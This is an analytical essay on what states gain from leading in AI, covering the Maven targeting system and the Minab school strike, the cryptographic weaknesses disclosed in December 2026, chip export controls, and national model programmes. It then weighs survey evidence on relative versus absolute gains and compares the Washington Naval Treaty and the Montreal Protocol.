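Maven is military targeting software from the American company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on a single map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets. An operator can select a target, compare the weapons within reach and order the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

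Maven gave the United States a military edge, but it is less clear how much of that edge came from frontier AI. Maven's frontier model was Claude, Anthropic's language model, and accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, but The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes Claude as a late addition that coordinates Maven's other parts. If so, Maven could presumably run without Claude, with more steps done by hand, though the article acknowledges that its description of the system is somewhat speculative.

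Earlier results suggest that the gains come more from the surrounding system than from the frontier model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir and Anthropic did not announce their plan to bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, and CSIS notes that no other frontier developer was on those networks before them. The hundredfold reduction in staff therefore owed little to frontier language models.

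Language models do seem to speed up targeting, though the figures come from one official's estimate. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. If the two effects multiply, a job that once took 50 hours would take the Americans one hour, and an opponent with computer vision but no language model five. That difference could matter a great deal in a war between equals.

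The Pentagon has since run a rough experiment by replacing Claude after a dispute over contract terms. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven had switched to other models months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael added that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

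Both men had reasons to play down the loss, since the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court and Palantir sells Maven. Even if their statements are taken at face value, the switch mainly shows that one frontier developer can replace another, because most of the substitutes came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A better test would be to run Maven on a model a year or two behind the frontier.

Restrictive software can also keep officials from getting the full value of a good model. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. This twelvefold difference has more to do with what the software around the model allows than with who leads at the frontier.

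Speed did not guarantee accuracy. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts reach at least 175. Sources told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the recommended targets, according to a summary of Bloomberg's investigation in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

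In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not linked to the main intelligence database. US officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

In late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's share of the blame was still in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A slower process might have led to the same mistake, but it would have left more time to catch it. Sankar says that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours,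 which would give that person about 14 seconds per strike.

Iran had no comparable system and a much weaker air force, so the war is poor evidence about how AI would affect the balance between the United States and China. It is better evidence about what a state would lose by stopping development. The state would keep much of its present edge, because that edge comes from data, software and trained staff, and a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would leave existing models in service. A state can even buy this kind of edge without having its own frontier developer, as NATO did when it acquired Maven in 2025. But a state that stopped alone could not keep up with the improvements that later models bring to a rival's system.

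### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

At the end of the year, frontier models directly produced an advantage. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the newer post-quantum encryption standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt. The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods.

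Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, The Record).

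This is close to a pure positional gain. A state that knows of such a weakness has an advantage over a rival only until the rival finds the weakness too or moves its networks to the new standards. Suppose the knowledge is worth 40 a year while all of a rival's networks are still exposed, and the rival moves them at a steady pace over four years. On average, half of the networks are exposed during that time, so the knowledge is worth 80 in total. If the rival moves them in two years, the knowledge is worth 40.

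The pace of the move to post-quantum encryption varies widely. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Britain still expects its highest-priority systems to finish by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, but that share is a poor measure of how much of the country's secret information is protected.

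On 2 December the National Security Agency, which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's wider call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anyone could read these warnings, including governments whose networks the United States might want to enter. The US government could have kept quiet in the hope of using the weaknesses for longer.

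Washington may therefore value the safety of its own networks more than access to other countries' networks. It may also have concluded that the advantage would not last. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, and they noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." Either way, the government gave up part of a positional gain for an absolute one, since secure networks are worth having whatever a rival knows. It kept the details secret, which preserves some of the advantage until other countries have moved.

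A state that had given up frontier AI while others continued would have had to depend on someone else's warning. Britain got one from the United States through classified channels, but a rival could expect only the public warning. The rival could still protect itself by adopting the new public standards, so its loss would depend largely on how quickly it did so. If every developer had stopped before the discovery, no state would have gained this advantage through AI, but the weaknesses would still exist and governments would have had less reason to fix them quickly.

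### Chips as leverage

The United States has more control over the supply of computing power than over the supply of mathematical ideas. American firms hold roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, according to former Pentagon official Colin Kahl in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). American firms also design the most advanced AI chips.

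The United States began restricting exports of such chips to China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes successive packages of rules that added technologies, changed the performance limits for chips and extended American controls to goods made abroad. The first package involved Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes, and both still resist parts of it.

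In December 2025, Trump loosened the policy, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. According to Kahl, the reasoning was that selling "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and reinforce American technical standards without endangering the lead. He warns that the chips could instead help Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into factories and machines.

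The controls have been expensive for the seller. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. At that rate, lost sales would have reached $32 billion in a full year, or about 0.1 percent of US output. The government agreed that summer to grant licences for the H20.

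These figures put a rough price on position, but the government made the decision and Nvidia's shareholders bore the cost, so the figures reveal less about the government's priorities than its own spending would. The reversals on the H20 and the H200 suggest either that Washington wants to be ahead but will give up only so much for it, or that officials disagreed about whether selling these chips would reduce the lead at all.

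The controls are also only partly an example of coercive leverage. To coerce China, the United States would have to offer the chips in return for some change in Chinese conduct. It has mostly withheld them to slow a competitor down, which protects a military and technical lead. Sales to other countries look more like leverage, because a government that depends on American chips has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The same aim was used to justify withholding chips from China.

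This kind of leverage weakens as the other side learns to do without what it is denied. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that a shortage of computing power has pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. They accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. Ideas about AI spread much faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A lead in chips is therefore a better source of leverage than a lead in methods.

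### Who gets the most capable models

Developers now hold back some abilities even from paying customers. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model in September 2026, it said the model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A foreign government outside that group has to defend its networks with a weaker tool while the restriction lasts.

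In the best-documented refusal of 2026, Anthropic rejected contract terms sought by its own government. The company already supplied Claude to the Pentagon, which wanted a new contract to allow "any lawful use" and to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

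The Pentagon's conduct suggests that a supplier gains little leverage by refusing a customer that has several equally good suppliers. Instead of making concessions, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers by September, according to Michael. The change took effort because software needs special preparation before it can run on classified networks. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and he also worried about what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier.

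Other governments are in a weaker position because the leading suppliers are all in one country. If Washington told American developers to cut off a foreign state, that state would have to turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Washington's leverage would depend on the gap between the model the state lost and the best one it could run itself. Kahl considers the difference between American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting, translation and routine code, so a cut-off would do little harm to those tasks. It would do more harm to cyber operations, where Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models in the July tests.

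None of these cases involves one government refusing another a model to extract a concession. So far, this leverage is only a capability, which the United States has and other governments have reason to fear. An agreement that guaranteed access would reduce the leverage without requiring anyone to stop developing AI, if the other governments believed the guarantee.

### Prestige and national models

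American officials openly claim first place in AI. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Vice President JD Vance promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares the AI race with the space race, which the United States won.

These claims are weak evidence of a desire for prestige, because they usually come with another reason. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Arbel and Tokson quote Vance's fear of dependence, that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also point out that companies and politicians appeal to the race when they oppose regulation at home. A speech takes little money or effort, so it reveals less about a government's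 priorities than a budget does.

Spending on national models looks like better evidence, since a government could often use a cheaper or better foreign model. But the details of these programmes point in different directions:

- South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build domestic models, with a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading foreign ones.
- Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It was less capable than the best open-weight models of the time, but its training data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German.
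- AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch to serve the languages of South-East Asia. It built later versions on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

South Korea's target of 95 percent makes more sense as insurance against losing access to foreign models, or as support for domestic industry, since a state that mainly wanted to be first would probably aim higher. Singapore's change of method suggests that it cared more about the languages than about having an entirely national model. The Swiss case is harder to interpret, because its developers also emphasized publishing their data and methods, which may have brought them a different kind of prestige.

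The motives matter because they differ in whether another state's success would spoil the gain.

| Motive for a national model | What would satisfy it | Does the gain vanish if a rival has an equally good model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being cut off | An adequate model that the state can run itself | No |
| Protection of domestic industry | Customers and skilled jobs at home | Partly, if firms compete for the same customers |
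| Language and culture | Good performance in the state's own languages | No |
| Prestige | A high rank | Yes |

Only prestige requires rank for its own sake. Fear of being cut off comes from a rival's leverage, so secure access could remove it even if the rival stayed ahead. Public funding for a national model is therefore poor evidence that a state would refuse to stop unless it came first. Prestige may still play a part, since a minister can want both security and prestige, but a budget doesn't show how much each matters. It would be stronger evidence if a state kept paying for small improvements in rank when its older model already met every practical need.

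### Whether the United States and China want the same lead

All of this assumes that observers can tell who is ahead. Kahl doubts that they can, because the United States and China are following different paths. He divides the competition into the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technology and standards that other countries use, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others, so he expects each country to be ahead in some. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, counts at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

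The two countries' investments give this some support. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts an American bet of hundreds of billions of dollars on very large models with a Chinese plan to spread AI through industry using incentives and sanctions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports a Chinese AI expert's view that China's companies have concentrated much more on robotics and other physical uses, although the biggest also pursue artificial general intelligence.

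If the two governments value different leads, their positional gains need not cancel. Suppose the United States leads in frontier models and values that lead at 30, while China loses only 10 by trailing. Suppose also that China leads in industrial AI and values that lead at 30, while the United States loses 10 by trailing. Each then has a positional gain of 20.

If a treaty stopped frontier development and erased the American lead, the United States would lose 30 in positional value, while China would gain 10 and keep its industrial lead. The United States would have reason to demand compensation or a freeze that preserved its lead. The positional gains and losses from stopping together cancel out only when both sides value the same lead equally.

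The weak point of the argument is that conduct reflects constraints as well as aims. A government whose companies cannot buy enough chips may promote cheaper models and factory robots because it has no better option. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether Beijing is racing to the frontier or putting adoption first and occasionally producing a large model to signal progress and keep the United States focused on the frontier. Outsiders would see Chinese companies releasing strong models in either case.

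Some advantages can also be measured the same way for both countries, whatever their industrial plans. Both governments want to keep intruders out of their networks, and a secret weakness in widely used cryptography would be valuable to either. Kahl's argument is therefore more convincing about economic leadership than about cyber operations. Sales of the H200 offer a partial test of Chinese aims. If Chinese developers use the extra computing mainly to train larger models, the shortage of chips was probably holding them back. If they use most of it to run existing models in industry, it is more likely that the two countries' goals really differ.

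## Surveys and experiments on position against absolute gain

A government's conduct reflects its constraints as well as its aims, so its aims are hard to infer from its conduct. Researchers can get around this problem by asking people to make a hypothetical choice between having more and having more than others.

### Houses, holidays and incomes

Frank describes two such choices. In the first, a person can have a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. In the second, a person can have four weeks of holiday a year while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most people choose the four weeks. Frank concludes that housing is more positional than leisure, an imbalance like the one that drives the arms races he describes.

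However, being ahead means giving up a quarter of the house but half of the holiday. Suppose a person values an outcome at their own amount minus ψ times what others have, the payoff used earlier for two rival states. They will prefer the smaller house if 3,000 − 2,000ψ is more than 4,000 − 6,000ψ, that is, if ψ exceeds 0.25. They will prefer the shorter holiday only if ψ exceeds 0.4. Someone with a ψ of 0.3 for both goods would give the usual answers, choosing the smaller house and the longer holiday, so these answers alone do not prove that people care more about rank in housing.

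Surveys that cover many goods are better evidence. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health choices of this kind. For income, the options were to earn $50,000 while others earn $25,000, or $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income, a choice that implies a ψ above 0.29. The worked example of two equal states corresponds to a ψ of 0.4.

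The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes their findings that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time was the least positional. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional. Respondents chose position more often for public goods than for private ones.

Questions about houses and incomes are weak evidence about rivalry between states. Frank argues that people compare themselves mainly with those nearby, and that comparisons with distant people usually don't matter. If people did judge national gains the way they judge personal ones, they would value better medicine from AI almost as much when a rival country had it too.

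### Choices between nations

David Rousseau tested claims from the relative-gains debate on individuals in *Motivations for choice* (2002). *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) describes one of his experiments, which he ran with students at four American universities and separately with members of the public in Virginia. He asked participants whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to a partner, and varied only the partner country. Support was higher when the partner was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan.

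The gap was the same size in every version, so this experiment shows that the partner's identity matters but doesn't show how much the gap matters. Rousseau concluded more broadly that concern for relative gains depends on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people looked for an equal division instead. Others cared about relative gains when they could win something, but about absolute gains when they could lose something.

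In 2001, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro also varied the gap, using twelve scenarios in which the trading partner was rich or poor and an ally or an enemy. Their American respondents favoured restricting trade most when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a larger experiment on a national sample of 2,350 Americans. They told each respondent that a trade policy would create jobs in the United States and eliminate them in its partner country, do the reverse, or create jobs in both. Respondents rated the policy on a four-point scale, and support was 69 percent higher when the United States gained than when it lost. When a policy eliminated one American job and created 1,000 abroad, only 22 percent favoured it.

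With the American gain held constant, average support for the policy was about the same whether the partner country gained or lost. The means were 2.78 in one condition and 2.74 in the other, a difference well within chance. But two groups had opposite preferences. People who scored high on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone prefers hierarchy to equality, liked the policy better when the partner lost jobs, while people who scored low preferred that both countries gain. The half of the sample who had earlier said that trade helps other countries and hurts the United States also preferred the policy that hurt the partner.

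Yeung and Quek point out that this design mixes two motives, because a partner that loses jobs both falls behind and suffers harm. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they separated the motives in an online experiment with 1,733 Americans. Respondents read about either a plan to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries, or a plan to impose them, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X".

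Some respondents in each group also read a comparison between Americans and the partner's citizens, who would gain significantly more than Americans under the first plan and lose significantly more than Americans would gain under the second. Respondents rated their support on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Plan and partner | Support without the comparison | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
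| Both gain, Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| US gains, China loses | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| US gains, Country X loses | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that position matters to citizens. Americans liked a profitable deal less when they learned that China would profit more. But average support stayed above the midpoint of 3, so position reduced the appeal of the absolute gain without cancelling it.

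Respondents liked the second plan less when the partner lost more, even when the partner was China, whereas people who wanted only the largest possible lead would have liked it more. Yeung and Quek attribute this response to a reluctance to profit from harming others, though some respondents may have worried about retaliation. The result suggests that many people dislike being overtaken but do not want their rival to be worse off.

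The drop is larger for China than for Country X, which suggests that hostility or fear plays a part, since people who cared only about rank would dislike any partner's larger gain equally. But the difference between the two drops is 0.42, about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The drop for Country X could also be due to chance.

Most of this research used American respondents. In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee (2020) compared the United States with Canada, where people think less competitively, and found that competitive attitudes strengthen people's tendency to favour their own country's workers over foreign ones. If they are right, results from the United States may overstate how much position matters to citizens elsewhere.

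### What polls ask about AI

Many Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls and found that between 55 and 77 percent wanted a slower pace or thought the current one was too fast. Slowing down is a much weaker step than renunciation, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

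How large the majority is seems to depend on whether the question mentions a rival, and on what it says restraint would cost.

- Gallup mentioned no rival. In its survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if progress became slower as a result, and 9 percent preferred speed.
- Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not say that the United States would fall behind.
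- A Politico poll from September 2026 did raise that possibility. As Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.
- Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and the lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose the rules.

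The polls differ in their samples, dates and wording, so the mention of falling behind may not explain all of the drop from 80 percent to an even split. In the Change Research poll, a majority still chose the rules when the question mentioned falling behind. Most voters in an earlier survey by the same firm supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress, so those who chose the rules probably still cared about position.

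All of these questions concern restraint by the United States, and none covers the case where China slows down too. Someone who accepts a slowdown even if it means losing the lead should find a joint one easier to accept, so polls that mention falling behind probably understate support for a joint slowdown.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer to renunciation but blurs this distinction. It measures support for banning advanced AI by averaging the answers to three statements. One supports "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which could mean a ban in one country or in all. The other two support global bans, one on data centres large enough to train such systems and one on developing sentience in AI. The average cannot show whether respondents would want their own country to stop alone.

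Other polls ask directly about leadership. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over said it was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

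RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) comes closest to separating the desire for absolute gain from the desire for position. RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, and how concerned they would be if China did. On both questions, 72 percent answered with at least 6 out of 10. People who knew more about AI put more weight on American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that support for American leadership is more about the technology's opportunities, while concern about a Chinese lead is more about rivalry with China in general.

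That reading is plausible, but both questions are about who leads. A respondent who rated American leadership 10 out of 10 may have been thinking of better medicine, a stronger army or national pride. If the same medicine would arrive even if China led, only military strength and national pride depend on position.

Respondents may also be mistaken about where the countries stand. In the Pew survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 18 percent thought they were about equal. Most of the rest weren't sure. To someone who believes China already leads, a question about giving up the American lead makes little sense, and a joint halt may look like a way to preserve China's advantage.

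### A question that would separate the two parts

None of these polls keeps the national benefit the same while varying the rival's position. A better survey would describe an AI programme that raised American incomes by, say, 5 percent over ten years and improved medical treatment. Researchers would tell one random group of respondents that China's AI would then be a year behind America's, another that it would be level, and a third that it would be a year ahead. Differences in support between the groups would show how much respondents care about America's position when the absolute gain is the same.

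| What respondents care about | China behind | China level | China ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute gain only | High | High | High |
| Being first | High | Lower | Lower |
| Not falling behind | High | High | Lower |

To distinguish fear from a wish for rank, the researchers could tell half of each group that inspectors had confirmed that neither country could use AI to attack or coerce the other. If the penalty for a Chinese lead disappeared in that half, fear would have caused it. Any penalty that remained would be closer to a concern for prestige. This test applies Powell's distinction between constraints and tastes.

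Another pair of questions would measure support for giving up frontier AI. One group would consider stopping while China continued, and another would consider stopping together with China, under inspections that both sides trusted. The difference in support between the groups would indicate how much position matters. Any remaining opposition to a joint halt would mostly reflect the absolute loss. In the worked example, the loss from stopping falls from 100 to 60 when the rival stops too.

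In Mutz and Kim's experiment, respondents thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, although the stated American gain was the same. A survey on AI should therefore ask people how large they believe their own country's benefit to be. Otherwise, a drop in support when China is ahead might only mean that respondents doubted the stated 5 percent benefit.

Detecting an effect as small as the one for Country X would also require large groups of roughly 600 people per version, about three times as many as Yeung and Quek had. Detecting an effect as large as the one for China would take little more than 100 per version.

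### From citizens' answers to governments' choices

Even a well-designed survey of the public would not show what the officials who negotiate treaties want. None of the experiments above sampled officials, who may know more about military risks and have careers that depend on national standing. Hendrix reports that in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

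A government also listens to its own supporters more than to the average citizen. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans and people leaning Republican considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. A Republican president could therefore lose support among Republicans by signing a treaty that most voters would accept.

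Hypothetical answers have no consequences for the respondent, and behaviour sometimes contradicts them. Most Americans say a Chinese lead would worry them, but RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's US stores after its release in January 2025. Using a free app is a small matter, though, and people can do so while still wanting American models to be better. Behaviour can also confirm a concern for position. Frank cites a study in which women whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25 percent more likely than others to seek paid work.

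Unlike opinion surveys, laboratory games make players act against each other. The economist Marie Claire Villeval and co-authors had players choose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival while their economic prospects were declining, constant or growing. Conflict was most common when prospects declined and least common when they improved. If states behaved similarly, a joint halt that deprived both sides of years of growth might make them more hostile to each other, even though neither had fallen behind. Sharing the benefits of existing AI could then help keep the peace and compensate for the absolute loss.

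## Past treaties: what states gave up and what they received

Treaties show what governments have actually accepted, rather than what people tell pollsters they would accept. Three are useful to compare because states gave up something different in each. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which are worth having mainly if the other side's fleet is weaker. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals (used in refrigerators and spray cans) that are equally useful to a country whatever others have. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers nuclear technology, which can produce both electricity and bombs.

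### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger fleets. Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, the two types known as capital ships. In November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships, scrap many of those they had, and keep their fleets at a fixed ratio.

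Five states signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It lists by name the ships each state could keep and limits total tonnage (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| State | Capital ships kept at first | Long-term limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the US limit | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
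| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Each state had to make its surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty taking effect, and to sink them, scrap them or turn them into targets within 18 months. The signatories also agreed not to sell or give warships to other navies, so no state could strengthen an outsider with the ships it had to give up.

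Proportional limits need no compensation if both sides care only about the ratio between their fleets. Suppose one navy has 1,000 units of tonnage and its rival has 600. If both scrap half, they have 500 and 300, so the smaller fleet is still 60 percent as strong as the larger, and both sides save the cost of building and crewing the ships. The larger navy's lead shrinks from 400 units to 200, so it would lose something if it valued the size of that lead. But the ratio usually predicts the winner of a fleet battle better than the difference does.

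France and Britain received no payment for giving up battleships, but the treaty did save money. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, finance ministers slashed defence budgets over the next five years, and the navies scrapped their ships as the treaty required.

Japan wanted something in return because it disliked the ratio itself. Its naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70 percent of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of what an attack required. If Japan had 60 percent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times the size, which was more than enough.

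Japan accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the Pacific. The United States could not fortify Guam or the Philippines any further, so an American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would arrive without a well-equipped base nearby. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. Japan accepted a weaker position in ships in return for a stronger one in bases, so its compensation was also positional. Money probably could not have replaced it, since money would not have kept the American fleet away.

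Costlow doubts that the treaty achieved much. He argues that arms control generally confirms decisions that governments have already made, and that in 1922 all three leading naval powers already wanted to limit their fleets. He is partly right, since Congress was pressing President Harding to hold a conference and voters were tired of paying for ships. But the governments had not simply lost interest in naval strength, because they competed in the types of ship that the treaty did not limit.

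The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers at 10,000 tons each and their guns at eight inches, but it did not limit how many a state could build. States almost at once began to compete by building cruisers close to these limits. The British insisted on keeping 70 cruisers of various sizes, and in the years after the treaty they laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the Americans and Japanese combined. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the treaty's tonnage ratios to cruisers and failed.

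Another conference, in London in 1930, produced a compromise. Japan got 69.75 percent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to delay finishing its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so that Japan would still have 72 percent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted because he thought Japan could not win a naval arms race. A gunman shot him six weeks after he secured approval for the treaty in Tokyo, and he later died of his wounds.

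On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The accompanying note from Japan's ambassador called for "the discontinuance of the ratio system" (Saito, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan wanted a common upper limit for the three largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, and in January 1936 the Japanese delegation walked out of another conference in London.

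Hamaguchi's reasoning suggests that Japan left a bargain that served it well. In an open race, the richer United States could build far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. Congress had already approved more than 100 ships and over 1,000 aircraft in 1934. After the Second World War, Japanese historians concluded that their country's relative strength had grown while the naval limits were in force.

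Status partly explains Japan's wish for parity. By 1936, years of bargaining over ratios had turned them into measures of national standing, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article. A ratio of 5 to 3 could make Japan safer and still give it inferior status. But status was not the only motive. A faction of admirals hostile to the treaties had taken control of the navy, Japan had invaded Manchuria, and it soon began building the world's largest battleships.

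The absolute value of warships had changed too. In the 1920s, governments believed that cutting arms spending would make their countries richer. By the mid-1930s, public spending seemed to be ending the Depression, even when it went on warships, so limiting fleets now seemed to mean giving up jobs. The naval case therefore supports only the conclusion that proportional limits can restrain a contest over position without payments, as long as both sides accept the ratio and give up little else by stopping.

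### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used to cool refrigerators, make foam and propel sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. For a state, giving up CFCs was an almost purely absolute loss, and the benefit was also absolute because everyone shares the ozone layer.

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, a change they could afford. China and India stayed out. They had done little to damage the ozone layer, and both expected many more of their citizens to buy refrigerators, which then used CFCs. Without them, rising CFC use in the developing world could have undone much of the cut.

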